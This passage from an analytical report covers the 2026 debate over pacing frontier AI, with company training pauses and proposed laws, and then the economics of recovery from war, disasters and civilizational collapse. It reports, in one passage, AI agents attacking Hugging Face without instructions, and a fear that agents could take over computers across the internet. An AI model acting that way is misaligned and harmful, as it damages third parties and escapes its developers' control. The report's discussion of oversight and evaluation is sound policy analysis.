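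In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

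1. Each leading AI company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

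Anthropic committed to the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk also supported Amodei's call, but thought research was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. That is much less than the 13 years between the warning about CFCs and the treaty. But AI researchers can experiment on the systems they already have, while atmospheric scientists had to wait for measurements from Antarctica.

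### What the companies actually paused

By December the two leading companies had stopped or delayed some of their own training:

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | What it released in November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

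The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, and the company's *Path to Astra* gives the length of the pause. OpenAI later postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) reports that OpenAI released two newer models on 17 November and that neither company had announced a general halt.

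Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). No security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), though smaller research projects continued.

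Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The company had already listed the delay as a business risk in an October document for investors, before its stock market listing. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk.

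Evaluators inside the companies could settle such questions. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

### From voluntary promises to law

The September paper on an intelligence explosion recommends that governments go further. Its authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. In GovAI's summary, the recommendations fall into three groups. Governments should use auditors and compulsory reports to find out how much AI research the companies have automated. They should develop ways to control the pace, including a speed limit on new capabilities, the power to shut down risky experiments, and methods for verifying an international agreement. They should also prepare emergency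 plans for cyberattacks, epidemics and mass unemployment.

This last group would help even if nobody managed to slow AI down, because emergency plans let people respond faster to a dangerous discovery. A speed limit gives them more time to respond.

The day after the paper appeared, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. That month the White House also announced a channel between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

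On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI can improve itself, and control how fast the most powerful models advance. UA.News reports that, to control that pace, he would rather ban companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards than limit their computing power. States could pass stricter laws.

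The proposed limit on self-improvement would start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait. If a company needs four months to build each new model and can't start on the next until the wait is over, a 14-day wait would make each cycle about 12 per cent longer, and the proposed law would make it 50 to 75 per cent longer. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working on the next model with the help of older ones.

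OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards for each level of ability before moving to the next, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

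By early December these were still proposals. A letter, a voluntary accord and two detailed plans had appeared in about four months, which was quick by the standards of the ozone treaty. But work on a binding agreement had barely begun, and the ozone negotiators had needed most of their time to reach that stage.

### The case against slowing down

Some opponents of slowing down think that who wins the AI race matters more than how fast it moves. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. If each government suspects that the other would use a slowdown to get ahead, neither has much reason to slow down first.

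Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks a complete pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are so large. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese companies don't slow down too.

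If AI can bring forward many cures, slowing it down would also mean more deaths from disease. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Supporters of a slowdown have to weigh more deaths like his against a disaster that may never happen.

Other critics object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially with the leading company guiding it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that suit it. Strict rules can protect a leading company from smaller rivals. But DuPont also stood to gain from a ban on CFCs, and the ban was still a good idea.

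The comparison with CFCs is also less encouraging because CFCs had good substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, so hardly anyone had to give up anything they valued. A company that slows its AI research has no equivalent substitute to sell, and its customers can go to a rival.

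## How Germany and Japan recovered after 1945

Even if governments respond too late to a ruinous discovery, the damage counts as unrecoverable only if it lasts for decades. People who doubt it would last that long usually cite the recovery of Germany and Japan. Eleven years after losing the Second World War, both countries produced more per person than ever before.

### What the war destroyed

According to Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), American bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 Japanese cities it targeted and two-thirds of their productive capacity. The bombing killed 300,000 people and left 40 per cent of the population homeless. But much of the country escaped, and in a 1949 survey the government estimated that Japan had lost about a quarter of its national wealth in total.

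Western Germany lost about a fifth of its homes, but its industry suffered less damage. The historian Werner Abelshauser estimated that the region had more industrial equipment in 1945 than in 1936, because rearmament had added more than bombing destroyed.

Output fell much further than these losses would suggest. The table uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison:

| Output per person | Germany | Japan |
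|---|---|---|
| Fall from the wartime peak | about 64%, 1944–46 | about 53%, 1940–45 |
| Back at its 1938 level | about 1954 | about 1953 |
| Back at its wartime peak | about 1956 | about 1956 |
| Back on its earlier growth path | about 1960 | early 1960s |

The earlier path is Germany's trend from 1870 to 1913 and Japan's from 1870 to 1940. Choosing other start and end years would shift the recovery dates by a few years. Both countries passed the stricter test of recovery, which most countries fail after an ordinary banking crisis.

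### How an economy replaces lost capital

The standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, explains why destroyed factories need not make a country poor for long:

Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and roads), and L is the number of workers. A covers everything else that makes workers productive, such as knowledge, skills and institutions. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about one third.

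If a war destroys half the capital and nothing else, output falls by about 21 per cent, to 0.5^(1/3), or 0.79, of its previous level. Suppose annual investment before the war was 7.5 per cent of the capital stock. Of this, 4.5 points replaced worn-out capital (δ), and the other 3 points kept up with population growth of 1 per cent (n) and technological progress of 2 per cent (g).

After the war, people invest the same share of a smaller income. But income has fallen by only a fifth while capital has halved, so investment now equals about 11.9 per cent of the remaining capital. Capital grows by 7.4 per cent a year instead of 3, and the economy moves back towards its old path. Near that path, the gap closes each year by:

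(1 − α) · (n + g + δ) = 2/3 × 7.5% = 5%

After an economy loses half its capital, half of the resulting gap in output closes in about 13 years. Output per person returns to its old level sooner, in a little over seven years, because technology keeps improving.

Lost capital explains only a small part of the fall in Japan's output, though. Losing a quarter of all capital should have reduced output by about 9 per cent, but output per person fell by more than half. In early 1948, factories in western Germany had more equipment than in 1936 but were producing little more than half as much. They lacked coal, raw materials and transport, and their customers paid in money that was nearly worthless.

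A country can fix such problems much faster than it can rebuild factories. In June 1948 the western zones of Germany introduced a new currency and lifted many price controls. Industrial output in the American and British zones then rose by about half in six months, although part of the increase was probably production that firms had been hiding.

The growth that followed was also faster than the model predicts. After losing half its capital, an economy with these values would at first increase its output per person by about 3.5 per cent a year. Germany averaged about 7 per cent in the 1950s. Both countries were adopting American technology and moving workers from farms to factories. By 1973, Japan's output per person was about twice what its pre-war trend implied.

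Most of the capital in Germany and Japan survived the war, so their recoveries are weaker evidence than they first appear that an economy can recover from very great destruction. They are better evidence that output can fall by half or more and still return.

The model also assumes that a country has much of what Germany and Japan kept or received from outside. Most of their people survived, with their skills. West Germany even gained workers, because about 8 million refugees and expelled Germans had settled there by 1950. Both countries had engineers, managers and officials who knew how to run an industrial economy, and both could soon trade again.

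American aid never exceeded about 5 per cent of West Germany's national income in any year. It mattered more than its size suggests because it paid for imported food and raw materials when the country could export very little. Japan also received aid, and from 1950 its factories filled American orders for the Korean War. A disaster that hit every country at once would leave no rich, undamaged country to send help.

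### How bombed cities regained their people

Davis and Weinstein tested how lasting the damage was by studying 303 Japanese cities that had more than 30,000 people in 1925. The bombing left about 80 per cent of them almost untouched, so the economists could compare damaged cities with undamaged ones.

They measured how a city's growth from 1947 to 1960 depended on its growth from 1940 to 1947. Since people also moved for other reasons, they used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the part of the wartime change that the bombing caused. A coefficient of 0 would mean the loss was permanent, and −1 would mean cities had fully reversed it. The result was −1.05. When they allowed for how fast each city had grown before the war, the coefficient was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical city was back in its old position within twenty years.

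Government money for rebuilding made little difference. An unusually generous grant (one standard deviation more per person) made a city only about 2 per cent larger in 1960. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) found that bombed cities typically also regained their share of the country's manufacturing.

However, both results concern each city's size relative to the others. If every city in Japan had remained half as productive as before, the same method could still have shown a complete recovery. Also, most of the people who came back were refugees with homes or relatives to return to. In the 144 cities where anyone died, deaths averaged only 1 per cent of residents.

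The atomic bomb immediately killed more than a fifth of Hiroshima's people. The city still returned to its pre-war growth trend, though more slowly than other cities. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024), a block-by-block study of Hiroshima, found that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of business within five years. The site's natural advantages did not explain this. A plausible reason is that people thought it worth going back because they expected others to do the same. If so, a danger that made people doubt a place's future could prevent recovery even if the land was unharmed.

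### Losses that last for decades

The experience of Germany and Japan seems to contradict Cerra and Saxena's work on financial crises, which found that output usually never returns to its old path. An early version of their research found that, on average, countries do not regain the output they lose in wars either (Cerra and Saxena, 2005). The published version reported a partial rebound after civil wars, but the economist Hannes Mueller argued in a comment that they had coded civil wars incorrectly. With his correction, the average civil war lowers output by 18 per cent, more than any other crisis in their study.

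Not every war is followed by a strong economic recovery, and economists mention Germany and Japan so often partly because they did so well. In both countries the fighting ended completely and foreign armies kept order. After a civil war, fighting can start again, so investors have reason to wait or take their money abroad.

Comparing output after a financial crisis with its path during the preceding boom may exaggerate the damage, because the boom may have lifted output above what the economy could sustain. Cerra and Saxena found strong evidence that people are too optimistic about growth before such crises.

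Natural disasters are a better test of the growth model, because a storm destroys buildings without first causing a boom. In *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2014), Hsiang and Jina reconstructed how strongly 6,700 tropical cyclones hit each country between 1950 and 2008. They compared each country in the years before and after a storm, controlling for earlier storms.

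A cyclone more severe than 90 per cent of the others left income per person 7.4 per cent lower two decades later, a loss of nearly four years of normal growth. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of cyclone disasters* (2014) called this "not quite the Solow model". Missing capital alone could explain the loss only if the country still lacked about a fifth of its capital after twenty years.

The finding is less certain than one might expect from the number of storms studied. A loss of 7.4 per cent over twenty years is less than 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, so a small error in each year's estimate could add up to much of the total. Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues had found in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (2013) that even very large disasters had no significant lasting effect on output unless a political revolution followed, as in Iran and Nicaragua.

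Even if all the larger estimates are right, losses of 7 to 18 per cent are far from ruin. But they do show that economies do not automatically recover to their old path, and that recovery may be especially unlikely where storms or fighting recur.

### Recovery from the collapse of civilization

There is a small literature on much larger disasters, mostly by people who study threats to humanity as a whole. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on the subject, summarised it in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*. He thinks extinction after a collapse and collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but that nobody can rule them out. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Update on civilizational collapse research* (2020), likewise expected most collapses to be temporary, though he thought several kinds had more than a 1 per cent chance of happening within a century.

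These writers often use "recovery" for a much slower process than an economist would. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that the word has no standard definition in this literature. Someone worried about extinction would count it as a success if a civilization regained its technology after 500 years, but by the standard of several decades that would be an unrecoverable economic loss.

The growth model helps to identify what could make a loss last. With capital's share at one third, output per person eventually settles on a path proportional to:

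A · √(s / (n + g + δ))

Here, s is the share of output that people invest. The formula does not include the amount of capital left after the disaster, so a lasting loss requires people to become less productive, to invest less, or to lose capital faster year after year.

### Losing most of the people

In the model, a disaster that killed half the workers and left all the capital intact would raise output per survivor by about 26 per cent, because each would have twice as much capital. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century. According to A Happier World, which summarises a chapter by MacAskill, the plague did little to hold back Europe's economy or technology, although the population took two centuries to recover.

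A modern economy is more specialised, so losing half its people could stop some industries. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied what might follow a global catastrophe, reports one expert's claim that some specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40 per cent of people die or stop working, but she could not find a written source for it. She thinks that four billion survivors could keep power, water and food systems running in at least some regions.

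Her main question was whether the survivors would die out. She considers this exceedingly unlikely if 50 per cent of the world's population died, very unlikely if 90 per cent did, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99 per cent did, which would leave 800,000 people. The survivors would live in scattered groups facing different conditions. If there were 800 groups of 10,000 people and each had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of them all dying out would be 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000.

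That calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that it would understate the danger if they weren't. She calls her research a first step. For one important section, she spent five to ten hours on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts.

Surviving a catastrophe is also much easier than recovering from it economically. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez estimates that a population reduced by 90 per cent could return to its old size in about 100 years at the fastest growth rate on record, or 240 years at the rate of early farming societies. Until then, there would be fewer people to do research. With a tenth of the researchers, progress would at first be less than a fifth as fast as usual, according to the equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse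 use, unless AI systems survived to do the work.

### Losing knowledge

The most useful knowledge is usually the hardest to lose, because many people have it. Many more doctors know how infections spread than know how to operate on a brain. Wiblin and Harris report Rodriguez's rough calculation that many people with chemistry doctorates would survive even if 99 per cent of humanity died. There are also about 120,000 libraries, and in a dry climate many books would last for centuries.

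However, an example of a technology doesn't guarantee that anyone will copy it. Roman concrete buildings stood in plain view for centuries before builders widely used a comparable material again. People who are determined to learn can copy a technology much faster. In the nineteenth century, Japan sent people to Europe to study new machines, brought some of the machines back and worked out how to build them.

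How long it would take to start again is very uncertain. Jehn (2024) estimates about 5,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to a modern economy, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, and about 500 years from a pre-industrial economy. He added up typical times from different regions and periods, since no single society provides the whole sequence. Industrialisation arguably began independently only once, in Britain, so the figure for the last stage depends on very little evidence.

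Rodriguez expects recovery to take a couple of thousand years at most, because survivors would have tools and records that their ancestors lacked. Countries that can learn from industrial neighbours develop much faster. Jehn notes that the share of China's workers in farming fell from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years. The survival of at least one industrial region may therefore determine whether recovery takes decades or centuries.

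### Lasting damage to the environment

Damage to soil or climate that permanently lowered A by 30 per cent would be a level effect. If technology still improved by 2 per cent a year, output per person would pass its old level in about 18 years. Environmental damage therefore has to be extremely severe, or keep getting worse, to make an economy permanently poorer than it was.

Some of the best-known dangers are temporary. Rodriguez expects survivors of a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, to need unusual food sources for a decade at most. The ozone loss that CFCs could have caused would have lasted much longer.

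Depleted resources could also make it harder to rebuild. Early industry relied on coal near the surface, and people have already burned much of it. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would have great difficulty industrialising without easily accessible coal. Jehn raises the same concern about easily mined metals, though ruined cities would contain large amounts of refined metal. Scarce coal matters only if people lose nearly all their industry first, because a country that kept some power stations and the skill to build more would not have to industrialise from scratch.

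### When institutions collapse

The historian Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's political and social complexity (Roman, *Theories and Models*). By that definition, a society could collapse even if its factories and people were unharmed. Germany came close to this kind of collapse in 1945, when its government ceased to exist. But local officials often stayed in their jobs, and the occupying powers soon organised new authorities.

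Germany's later division shows how much recovery depends on the institutions that replace the old ones. East and West Germans had similar skills and a shared history, but by reunification output per person in the east was less than half the western level. Central planning was one reason, but the Soviet Union had also taken far more equipment as reparations from its zone than the Western Allies took from theirs.

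Modern institutions might be harder to restore. Manheim, in *Systemic Existential Risk*, suggests that growing complexity could inevitably make a society fragile, which would make complexity one of Bostrom's dangerous developments. *The people's history of collapse*, which discusses Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse*, argues that inequality also makes societies fragile and that democratic participation makes them more resilient.

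Wiblin and Harris report that Rodriguez reads research on hurricanes and tsunamis as showing that survivors mostly cooperate and rarely loot. But those survivors usually expect help within days, and nobody knows whether people would cooperate as well if they knew that no help was coming.

### A danger that keeps coming back

The bombing of Germany and Japan stopped in 1945, but a discovery that people cannot unlearn could cause damage again after each rebuilding. In the growth model, repeated attacks act like faster depreciation of capital and can hold output down permanently.

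With the values above, halving the path of output per person would require n + g + δ to rise fourfold, from 7.5 to 30 per cent. Attacks would have to destroy another 22.5 per cent of all capital every year, which is close to Japan's entire wartime loss. But if fear of attack also halved the share of output that people invested, destroying 7.5 per cent a year would be enough.

Few weapons or software flaws would stay that destructive for decades. Bostrom's "easy nukes" might, and so might a disease that returned whenever people gathered in cities. The model could also understate the damage, because it treats all capital as equally useful, whereas attackers would choose the most important targets.

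Repeated collapse is a slower version of the same problem. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining enough technology for a civilization to be able to destroy itself again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* therefore allows for several collapses in a row. If each collapse had a 10 per cent chance of being final, the risk of a final collapse over five of them would be 41 per cent. The chance for each collapse could fall if survivors learned from earlier ones, or rise if they used up more resources each time.

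### Rising output without human power

A different kind of permanent loss would not appear in output figures. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the economy and the state as AI replaces them. Governments and companies now need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives them a reason to treat people reasonably well. If machines filled those roles, that reason would weaken, and people might have no way to regain their influence.

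If output grows tenfold while the share paid to workers falls from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, their total pay falls by about 83 per cent. Rebuilding factories wouldn't help, because none would have been destroyed. Strikes would give workers little leverage, because production would depend little on their labour.

This loss doesn't meet this report's definition of an unrecoverable outcome, because output per person never falls. It also wouldn't require a ruinous discovery, only AI that did most jobs more cheaply than people. But in one respect, the argument that this loss could be permanent is stronger than the same argument about destroyed capital. After a war, capital is scarce and earns a high return, so investors have a reason to rebuild. No similar force would raise the value of human work if machines could do nearly all of it.

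People could still live well if they owned the machines or taxed them. Norway's citizens share in its oil wealth although few of them produce oil. But Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil, and governments elsewhere have used oil money to avoid depending on their citizens. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people secure ownership and political rights while employers and governments still need their work.
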